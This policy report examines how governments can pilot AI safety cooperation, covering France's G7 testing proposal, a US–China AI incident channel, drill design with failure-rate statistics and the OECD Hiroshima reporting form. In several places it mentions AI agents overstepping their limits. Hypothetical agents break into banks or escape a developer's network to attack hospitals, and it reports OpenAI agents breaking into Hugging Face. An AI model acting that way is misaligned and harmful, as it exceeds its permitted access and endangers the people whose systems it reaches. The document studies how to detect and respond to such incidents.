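The summit hosts (the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands) started the initiative with 35 signatories. The initiative asked governments to build international guidance into their national rules and invite foreign experts to review the results. Nuclear-armed China, India, Pakistan and Russia were not among the signatories. In October 2014 the Netherlands had the IAEA circulate the text so that any member of the agency could subscribe by letter.

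By March 2015 this looked like a failure, because no new country had subscribed and none of the 35 had reported to the agency on its progress. But Jordan, China and India subscribed later, which they could do because the hosts had moved the initiative to a permanent organisation before the summits ended. An early count can therefore underestimate the eventual support for an open initiative. Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear material, stayed out and didn't attend the 2016 summit.

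The 15 statements were connected to progress elsewhere. Twelve countries had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium since the summits began, and more than a dozen had asked for reviews of their nuclear security laws, though it isn't clear how many would have done so anyway. Several countries led statements, so the subjects didn't all depend on two chairs, as they did in the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism.

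But volunteers also decide which problems receive attention. Cann and colleagues credit the method with letting motivated countries go beyond a weak consensus, but warn that "less-motivated countries" could "fall through the cracks". Terrorists need only one poorly guarded store of nuclear material, which may well be in a country that didn't sign. The summits put some pressure on everyone, because leaders expected to face each other again in two years. The groups that continued after the summits ended in 2016 no longer had that pressure.

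### France's proposal for a G7 testing group

In September 2026 several G7 governments wanted a new body for AI safety. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

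France, which held the G7 presidency, proposed a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked for commitments to the group at ministerial meetings in September and October. She later told the French Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach. It wasn't ready to join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays her account from Politico Europe.

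The online meeting on 20 October therefore ended with a summary by the French presidency instead of a joint statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which relies on a provisional Japanese translation of the summary, reports that the ministers were able to consider several ways to strengthen coordination, including the high-level group. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that they also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. Both accounts describe options to consider, which did not require anyone to deliver anything.

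France has a reasonable case for better coordination. It argues in its summary that companies develop and deploy frontier models across borders, and the harm these models cause also crosses borders, so governments need a coordinated way to identify and report the risks. The G7 already has four channels that might handle an AI incident: one for digital officials, one for cybersecurity agencies, one that includes central banks and financial supervisors, and one for foreign ministries. If an AI agent broke into banks in three countries, officials in all four would have some responsibility, but none would clearly be in charge.

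An anonymous White House official called the French proposal a vaguely defined framework and said the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The first objection is fair, judging by what France has made public. Le Hénanff described a group that would test models, whereas the October summary described one that would coordinate the existing channels. Coordination needs senior officials who can be reached at night, while testing needs engineers with computers and access to the models. The summary also didn't say who would lead the group or what it would produce first.

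The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker. A fifth body could add to the confusion, but it could also save work if it had the authority to decide which of the other four should respond. France could have answered both objections with a page of terms of reference, including a six-month limit.

Better drafting might not have been enough. The United States had gone along with the G7's exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, and it remains in a network with eight other countries and the EU that works on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* It evidently accepts some technical cooperation when the task is specific. But neither activity gives foreign governments a say in whether an American company may release a model. If the administration objects to giving them that say, it would reject a precise version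 of the French proposal too.

French motives may also have worried Washington. At the Évian summit in June, Europeans sought "checks on American dominance" in AI (Associated Press, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). A group that France described as a safety measure could look to American officials like a way to supervise American companies from abroad.

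The White House prefers to deal with the companies itself. The official pointed to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed its AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

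The American arrangement is closer to a proper tasking than anything France has published, because it names companies, products and dates. Its weakness is supervision, since the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and other governments may learn nothing unless the companies or the White House decide to tell them. The French group could complement the arrangement by specifying which audit results G7 governments should share.

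Le Hénanff planned to resume the talks in December, but neither government had announced a result by 3 December. France's G7 presidency ends with the year, and the United States is next in the rotation. A proposal not agreed by the end of December would need the support of the United States, which refused it, or would have to proceed outside the G7.

France has already started looking for willing countries in Europe. The French minister Le Hénanff said she would use INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and safety, and Inria, a public research institute for digital science. On 1 December she and other EU ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels, where Hungary's technology minister, Zoltan Tanach, said the EU should initiate an international agreement. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* gives no date or draft for the agreement.

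### Testing models without the United States

The other six G7 countries could set up a group without the United States, but most developers of the most capable models are American, so the group would have less control over its work than the five countries that developed reactor fuel had over theirs.

Access would be the main problem. Anyone can test a released model through its public service, and engineers can study a model in detail if its developer publishes the weights. To test a model before release, or without its safeguards, the group would need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic might agree, since they promised in the Paris call of November 2026 to open their models to qualified independent experts. But the US government can overrule them. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that in June President Trump told Anthropic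 to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds. G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. A similar order during a test could lock out most of the six countries' experts.

The six would have some leverage. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, and the same customers could ask for test results before they buy. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But the Commission's confidentiality rules would limit what it could share with Canada, Japan or Britain. The power also applies to models put on the European market, so a company could respond by releasing a model there later, or not at all.

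Incident reports would be easier to obtain, but they would be incomplete. Hospitals, banks and ministries in the six countries could report attacks on their own systems, wherever the model's developer was based, but they couldn't report a near miss inside an American laboratory. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other governments could learn about it because the companies disclosed it, and Solomon discussed it directly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Governments couldn't ask about a similar incident if they never heard of it.

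A group without the United States would therefore be worth starting if it kept to work it could do alone. It could write a common test for one danger, try it on released models and publish the results. It could also collect incident reports from organisations in its member countries. It should not promise to screen models before release, which is what Solomon's board was supposed to do. Governments that announced such a board without reliable access to the models might reassure the public about risks that nobody had checked.

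The six should also avoid repeating APEC's difficulty with late joiners. If the first version of their test expired after a year, the United States could still help write the second. In the meantime, it would make sense to share drafts through the existing measurement network because the United States is already a member.

Having many member countries would not by itself make up for the absence of the United States. 春夏冬 reports that the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in May 2024, had 69 countries and the EU by August 2026. That is impressive growth from a G7 initiative, but members only have to support the spirit of the process. They could help to spread a testing method, but they couldn't grant access to an unreleased American model.

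Britain will soon face the same choice in a larger forum. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to agree common AI standards in a "pact" at Manchester in November 2027. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an enikos.gr article relaying Politico's reporting, says a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing. The pact would need American and Chinese approval, according to the same article, so willing countries could not conclude it alone. But they could try out one test or one reporting form during 2027 and bring the results to Manchester, giving the United States and China something more definite to accept or reject.

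## Design the pilot

Governments that start with a small group usually hope to persuade the others later with results, and a badly designed pilot won't help them do that. Most of the design work comes before the pilot starts, as an invented example shows.

Four governments have agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's network and breaking into hospital computer systems abroad. Each has named an office to send and receive the warnings, but nobody knows yet whether anyone there would answer at night.

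### The steps in order

Officials start with the decision the pilot will inform. Here, ministers will decide in July whether to make the channel their official route for AI warnings or keep relying on embassies and personal contacts. An organiser should ask them what result would lead them to reject the channel. If they can't think of one, they have already decided, and launching the channel without a pilot would save money.

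The next step is to limit the pilot to one question, whether an unannounced message gets a competent reply within four hours. Officials will be tempted to add others, such as whether companies report incidents promptly or whether a warning helps the country that receives it. Those are good questions, but they need different participants and measures. A pilot with three questions can also easily produce two good results and a bad one, and ministers will then argue about which mattered.

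The participants should be the people who will do the job after the pilot. If a government plans to give the work to a night duty officer who also handles floods and power cuts, that officer should answer the drills. A team of cyber specialists would probably do better, but the organisers would learn little about how the officer would respond.

The pilot has to last long enough to include the conditions that might cause a failure, which for a warning channel are nights, weekends, public holidays and changes of staff. The four governments choose twelve weeks and 60 drill messages. Each government sends five messages to each of the other three (4 × 3 × 5 = 60), so each receives 15. A computer picks the times at random. With a 40-hour working week, 128 of the week's 168 hours fall outside office hours, so about 46 of the 60 messages should arrive then.

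To measure the result, the governments count a reply as competent only if a named person correctly restates which systems are in danger, says who is dealing with the problem, and gives that person's direct number. An automatic acknowledgement is not enough. Two graders from outside the four governments read the replies without knowing which country sent them. Every message begins with the word "exercise", because a realistic warning about an attack on hospitals could otherwise start a real crisis. The offices also record how many hours the work takes, since ministers will have to pay for it.

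The ministers then define success as at most one failure in the 60 drills. They also decide in advance how to count ambiguous cases. A message that goes astray because the sender used an old address counts as a failure, since a real warning would have gone astray too. Without that rule, someone could explain away failures after a bad week by blaming the sender.

The plan also has to specify who decides and what happens after a failure. The ministers decide on the basis of the graders' report, and the offices that run the channel may only comment on it. If the channel fails, the offices get one month to repair it and then face 60 new drills. A second failure ends the project, because without a limit people could repeat the trial until they got the result they wanted by luck.

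### How many drills are enough

A short pilot with no failures is weaker evidence that a channel works than ministers will naturally assume. A channel that fails 10% of the time would still pass all 20 of 20 independent drills about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

To find out what a clean record rules out, the governments can ask how high the failure rate p would have to be for 20 successes in a row to have only a 5% chance:

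(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

After 20 drills without a failure, the governments can be 95% confident that the channel fails less than about one time in seven, which is weak assurance for an emergency line. After 60 drills without a failure, this upper bound falls to 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a good approximation of the bound, 15% for 20 drills and 5% for 60.

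The governments can also work out how often a channel would pass under different rules:

| True failure rate | No failures in 20 drills | No failures in 60 drills | At most one failure in 60 drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 88% |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 66% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The ministers allow one failure in 60 drills because a rule of no failures would reject even an excellent channel, with a failure rate of 1%, 45% of the time. The stricter rule would keep out nearly all bad channels, while allowing one failure makes the ministers more likely to pass a mediocre one. If one drill does fail, the upper bound on the failure rate also rises from 4.9% to 7.7%. Ministers who think a missed warning is much worse than a few months' delay should choose the stricter rule.

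Allowing a second attempt also raises the chance that an unreliable channel passes. If the repairs change nothing, a channel with a 5% failure rate has a 35% chance of passing at least one of two rounds, compared with 19% for a single round.

All these figures assume that the drills are independent and equally likely to fail, but real failures cluster. If one office's phone is broken for a weekend, three messages may fail for the same reason. And if one careful officer answers most of an office's messages, the drills mainly test that officer.

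One office can also perform badly even when the average failure rate is low. If three offices never fail and the fourth misses one message in five, the average failure rate is 5%. In a pilot of 20 drills, the weak office receives only five messages and has a 33% chance of answering them all. With 60 drills it receives 15, and that chance drops to 3.5%. Even so, after 15 clean drills the upper bound on any single office's failure rate is still 18%. After twelve weeks, the ministers can make a claim about the whole channel but can say little about each country.

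Drills cannot show whether a government will want to answer in a real crisis. An official who replies to an exercise in twenty minutes may wait for a minister's permission during a real and embarrassing incident.

### What different pilots can find out

The four governments are testing feasibility, or whether something can work at all with the people and equipment available. A feasibility pilot can be small. Failure is often more informative than success, because if four well-funded governments can't keep a phone staffed, forty governments probably can't either.

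Other pilots compare options. The nine governments compared three-level and five-level scales by trying both on the same twenty incidents, and AI safety institutes can compare test methods in the same way when they examine the same models together. Organisers have to try every option on the same cases or assign cases at random, because otherwise the favoured option may get the easier ones.

Comparisons often need many more cases than officials expect. Say a phone line fails 5% of the time and a web portal 10%. The governments would need more than 400 drills of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would do better to compare something that varies with every drill, such as how many minutes the reply takes.

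A pilot of use at scale tests whether something that worked for a few enthusiasts still works with ordinary staff and budgets and a full load. For the warning channel, that might mean thirty governments, several messages at once and no help from the organisers. It costs far more than a smaller trial, so it makes sense only after a smaller trial has succeeded. Organisers get into trouble when they announce the result of a feasibility pilot as if they had tested use at scale.

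### How pilots mislead

The most extensive evidence on misleading pilots comes from China, where central ministries have long tried out policies in selected places before extending them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe these experiments as among the most systematic in history. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, also titled *Policy Experimentation in China*, reports that they collected 19,812 government documents and used them to build a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020.

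The abstract of Wang and Yang's working paper reports that more than 80% of the experiments favoured more economically developed places, and attributes much of this to misaligned incentives. An official whose career would benefit from a successful experiment has good reason to run it in a rich city with capable staff.

This distorts the result more when a policy's effect varies more from place to place. Suppose a permit system saves ten days in rich counties and two days in poor ones. If a quarter of all counties are rich, the national average saving is four days (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2). A trial with 80% of its sites in rich counties would show an average of 8.4 days, more than twice the true figure. The ministry could correct this if it had separate results for rich and poor counties, by weighting each result by that type's share of all counties.

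Extra effort is harder to correct for. Wang and Yang find that local politicians put in extra effort during experiments, and that this effort can't be replicated when the policy goes national. If officials in both rich and poor counties worked weekends to make the permit system succeed, the results would be too high in every county, and weighting the counties differently would not correct them.

Wang and Yang conclude that China's central government is "not fully sophisticated" in how it interprets trial outcomes. It may therefore fail to allow for bias in the results, and extend policies that looked better in the trial than they will elsewhere.

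China's experience won't transfer exactly to international pilots. Chinese local leaders depend on their superiors for promotion, whereas one government in a pilot can't promote another's officials. A rich city can also be a sensible place to start if the ministry only wants to know whether a policy can work at all. Wang and Yang explain in their summary for the Cato Institute that they are concerned with learning a policy's average effect, which requires representative sites.

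International AI pilots can still have the same problems. Governments volunteer for them, and those that do tend to have a safety institute and good engineers. The State Department's shipping platform under Pax Silica is due to start in Panama. Panama's economy depends on shipping, so its port and customs staff may be better prepared than those in countries that join in the second phase.

The sponsor can also be a problem, because a minister who has announced a pilot at one summit will want a success to announce at the next. If eight drills fail, the minister's staff may decide that a same-day reply was good enough, or report only that all four governments "took part". A published success rule makes this harder. Organisers can also include at least one participant who is likely to struggle, and run the pilot without staff or money that the full programme won't have. The graders' jobs shouldn't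 depend on the result.

### The UN's directory of cyber contacts

For cyber incidents, governments already have something like the invented channel. In 2022 the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on the security of information and communications technologies (ICT) agreed to set up a global directory of government contacts, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). The directory's draft purposes, listed in a 2023 letter from the OEWG's chair, include helping states communicate during "an urgent or significant ICT incident" and preventing misunderstandings.

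The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs invited countries to nominate contacts on 8 January 2024. Ninety-two countries, just under half of the UN's 193 members, had done so by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The office planned the first "ping" for 10 June.

A ping is a test message that a contact has to answer. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), found that a few secretariats of contact directories use pings to measure how long a contact takes to respond. It recommends that secretariats regularly ask for updates, because contact details go out of date.

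Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* later reported that most states had appointed contacts and joined the first ping. The UN office then planned a simulation exercise for early 2025. This order is sensible because a ping can reveal contact details that don't work before states rehearse a complicated incident.

But the ping was a much easier test than the four governments' drills. The date was public a month ahead, so contacts could plan to be at their desks. A contact can also answer a ping without understanding what response an attack on a power station would require. A ping from a central office tests the connection between that office and each country, while the directory is meant to help countries reach each other. The first 92 countries form 4,186 possible pairs (92 × 91 ÷ 2), and some of these are rivals that might ignore each other's messages.

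Taking part in a ping is a weak measure of success. Knowing how many contacts replied within a set time, and what happened to those that didn't, would be more useful, but the UN doesn't appear to have published this.

Before the directory opened, governments had suggested ways to keep it working. The PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* describes a proposal for regular communication checks, under which states would ideally nominate the contacts they already use in regional directories in Europe, the Americas and Southeast Asia. An officer who already answers messages from neighbouring countries is more likely to stay in practice.

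But not all states belong to a regional organisation with a directory, and some may lack the staff to answer at night. The OEWG's second annual progress report calls capacity-building an important confidence-building measure, and failed pings are an easy way to identify the states that need such help.

The working group's mandate ended in 2025, and that October UNIDIR held a meeting in New York on a "smooth transition" for the directory. An AI channel would likewise need someone to keep sending the test messages after the group that designed them has closed.

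### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche on why they might need one. He says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately.

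Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the two countries' first dialogue on AI that month, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and said the next exchange would take place by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China announced much the same (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

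The dialogue had named leads and a rough date, but the channel had no start date or definition of an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was unclear what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. A duty officer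 would need different instructions for these two kinds of incident.

People close to the Chinese negotiators had a similar list. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished an article on what the November dialogue might cover from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The topics included which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what to share, and what to do if one side failed to report.

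By early December the two governments had not publicly settled any of this. In a speech in New York around 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something he hoped to build with China, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, but the account in Global Times (2026) doesn't mention the channel.

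Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That could be an important understanding, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Officers on either side therefore have no text to work from.

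It isn't clear whether the November dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still discussing what it should cover. By 3 December neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened or been postponed, though they may have talked privately.

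They may also have had reasons to wait. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She said Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't really know whom to talk to. Before the summit, analysts in The Straits Times had expected the talks to survive the scandal.

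The US and Chinese armed forces have kept meeting without a finished agreement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2–3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai on 18–20 November. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still progressing slowly because officials in the US administration disagreed.

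The AI officials could likewise start drills before they agree on everything else. A first round needs only a duty officer on each side and a script about an invented agent attacking an invented hospital. The script would reveal nothing about either country's models, which matters because Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. If each side answered 30 drills without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate would be 9.5%.

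Invented incidents could also help with the definition. Each government could read the same twenty cases and separately mark the ones it would report. Negotiators could then focus on the cases where the two lists differ. Drills can't replace the domestic reporting that Triolo describes, though.

### Whether AI moves too fast for pilots

Critics may object that AI changes too quickly for careful trials. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Agents that could do two hours of a programmer's work at the start of a one-year pilot would be succeeded by agents that could do two working days' worth by the end. Officials might then have thoroughly evaluated a tool for controlling systems that are no longer in use.

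This is a good objection to some pilots. A test of whether models can carry out a cyberattack loses most of its value once every new model passes it. A capability threshold can become outdated before the officials testing it have written their report.

Procedures usually last longer than technical details. Somebody has to answer the phone when an AI agent causes trouble, whichever model it runs on. Rules on who may read a confidential report, or how outside testers get into a company's systems, don't depend much on the model either. Governments should therefore use pilots mainly for such procedures and put the technical details in an annex, which they can replace every few months without renegotiating the rest.

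Short trials help too. At the same rate of growth, task length increases by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month pilot, 2.8 in six months and 23 in eighteen months. The volunteers in the APEC privacy pathfinder took four years to go from launch to a system that leaders endorsed, and in that time task length would grow by a factor of about 4,000. The four governments can fit 60 drills into twelve weeks because they create the drills themselves instead of waiting for real incidents.

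A twelve-week pilot will miss some problems, such as an office whose staff answer well while the channel is new but lose interest after a year. After adopting the channel, the governments can run one or two drills a month to look for such problems.

Even a good procedure can become inadequate. A four-hour limit may be short enough for an agent that probes websites overnight, but far too long for one that spreads through networks in minutes. An office that can handle one warning a month may be unable to handle ten a day. The organisers can check for both problems by sending several messages at once and recording how many replies arrive within the first hour. They can also make the limit expire after a year unless the ministers renew it.

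A pilot doesn't have to delay protection either. The four governments can use their channel for real warnings from the first day, as long as they also keep their old contacts, because an untested phone line is better than none. They should be more cautious if the trial could do harm, for instance by giving outside testers access to a powerful model without its safeguards.

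## Try a reporting form or checklist on real organisations

Governments can drill a warning channel themselves because their own officials answer it, but a principle addressed to companies is harder to try out. In its code of conduct, the G7 asks AI developers to "invest in and implement robust security controls", and a company can endorse that sentence without changing anything. Before the principle can be tried out, somebody has to turn it into questions a company can answer or checks it can run.

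Specific questions produce much more useful answers than general ones. A company can easily say yes to "Do you have robust security controls?", but it has to give a number and a job title to answer "How many people can copy your most capable model, and who approves additions to that list?" A company that can't answer the second question learns something useful before it sends the form to anyone.

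### What a trial of a form can show

Drafters rarely notice which of their own questions are unclear, but they can find out by asking two people in the same company to fill in the form separately. If one counts a model that escaped its test environment for ten minutes as an incident and the other doesn't, the form needs to define "incident".

A trial can also measure how long a form takes to complete, if participants record their hours. Suppose a form has 39 questions and each takes two hours to draft, check and clear with lawyers. That comes to 78 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person. A telecoms company could easily spare that time, but a firm of five would lose a fifth of its staff for those two weeks.

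To learn whether answers can be compared, organisers need to test the form on the people who will read it, as well as on the companies that fill it in. They could give a buyer and a regulator the same two completed forms and ask which company does more outside testing. If the readers can't agree, the answers aren't comparable. Organisers who consult only the companies may miss this problem, since a company loses nothing when outsiders can't compare it with its rivals.

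### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

G7 leaders issued the code on 30 October 2023, five months after the tasking that began the Hiroshima AI Process. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, reprint its eleven actions, which ask developers to:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after release, and look for patterns of misuse
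3. Publish what their systems can and can't do
4. Share information and report incidents
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing risk
6. Secure their systems against intruders and insiders
7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. Prioritise research on safety and social risks
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change
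10. Support international technical standards
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property

An outsider can fairly easily check whether a developer has taken the third action by looking for the document. The ninth is almost impossible to fail, because almost any developer can point to a project in health or education.

The code had no monitoring mechanism at first. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, committed to developing one, and their digital working group gave the job to the OECD. Seventeen organisations helped shape the questionnaire, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

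The OECD then tested a draft form with 20 organisations from ten countries, which answered questions based on the eleven actions and commented on the form. The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024, although the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start. The participants ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI audits. The OECD promised to keep their answers confidential (OECD, 2024), which probably made the answers franker but meant that outside readers couldn't check whether they were comparable.

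Participants thought the form covered the right subjects and matched the code. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, they also found repetitive questions, unclear instructions and undefined terms, and worried about how others might use sensitive answers. In response, the G7 planned to shorten the text, compare it with other reporting schemes, build an online version and design a brand for organisations that took part.

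The trial tested only the form's wording. The OECD expected to finish the working version later that year whatever the participants reported, so the trial could not have led it to abandon the form. Testing the wording was a sensible use of seven weeks, but a successful trial of this kind doesn't show that reporting makes AI safer.

The OECD opened the finished questionnaire on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and asked for the first reports by 15 April. It had 39 questions in seven sections. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many were still unsure what some questions were for, how much detail to give, and whether to describe one model or the whole company. Several called the form repetitive and too long.

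Pilot participants had made some of the same complaints the previous summer. The OECD had presented their comments to G7 members on 18 September 2024, so it had more than four months to act on them. The form may have remained repetitive partly because the code itself deals with risk in its first, fifth and eighth actions. The G7 wanted a shorter form, which conflicted with its aim of keeping the form aligned with the code.

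The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) describes a simpler form that distinguishes companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. Each can focus on the questions relevant to its role, which deals with one of the main complaints from 2025. The new version also covers AI agents.

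### Who reports and who doesn't

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. In 2025, Japanese organisations filed nine reports, American organisations filed seven and French organisations filed none. French organisations filed ten in 2026, when France hosted the G7. The host seems good at recruiting organisations at home, so participation may depend partly on how much the next host cares about the scheme.

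Sixteen of the first 25 organisations filed again in 2026, counting an unnamed American entry that appears to be Google's. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported for more than a year. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations must report at least every 12 months and may lose their listing if they don't.

Pledges have not reliably predicted who files. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. By the end of November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. The rest may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but it had asked for reports by 1 September to include them in its next analysis.

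OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have filed in both years, and Cohere first filed in 2026. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has also filed twice. Meta and xAI have never filed, and Mistral AI pledged to but hadn't by the end of November. Meta and Mistral both helped design the questionnaire, so they're unlikely to have stayed away because they hadn't heard of it.

No Chinese developer appears on the list. Organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that formally adheres to the OECD's AI principles, and China does neither. The form therefore can't show how the companies behind many of the best openly available models manage risk.

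### What analysts found in the answers

In the fullest study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined whether the form had made companies' practices easier to compare, one of its stated aims. They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved.

It had done so only to a limited extent. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on a single model. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six as users of AI, and ten took another approach. A buyer comparing how two companies test their models could easily find a test described in one report and a general policy in the other.

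Length varied just as much. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic. Page count is a poor guide to quality, though, because about a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Short answers with good links can be very informative when a company files them, but if the company later changes the linked pages, nobody can tell what it originally reported.

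Most answers were too general to verify. Companies described attacks they had staged on their own models, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. They often didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how it did it. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had a policy but little about how they kept personal details out of training data.

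The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises an analysis of the first 20 reports. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Governments could use this finding to choose a subject for a pilot. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, where the public can't read it.

Many of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed found preparing a report as valuable as publishing it. Technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what, and several said this improved communication between them. That is plausible, but these organisations chose to take part and had reason to justify the effort.

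Ema and colleagues report that some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate their departments. The interviews produced no figures for the hours or money companies spent, which the OECD could have obtained by asking pilot participants to keep a record.

KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, saved time by giving the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the answers by hand. KDDI was open about this. But if a language model can complete most of a form from a company's website, the form gathers existing information in one place and reveals little that is new.

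### The European Union's assessment list

The EU had tried a checklist on real organisations five years before the Hiroshima pilot. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, with seven requirements:

- People keep control of the system
- It works reliably and resists attack
- It protects personal data
- Users can find out how it reaches its results
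- It treats different groups fairly
- It benefits society and the environment
- Somebody answers for the harm it does

The guidelines came with a draft list of questions that organisations could ask about their own systems.

The experts collected comments on the draft in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Participants could fill in an online survey or share good practices through the European AI Alliance, a public forum. The experts also held in-depth interviews with fifty organisations. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* adds that technical and non-technical people received separate questionnaires, which was a good precaution because engineers and managers would have to complete the list together.

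Interviews can uncover problems that a survey misses. An engineer may mark a survey question about human oversight as clear, then say in an interview that she took oversight to mean someone watching a screen all day. The interviewer can then ask what she would do if nobody were watching the screen.

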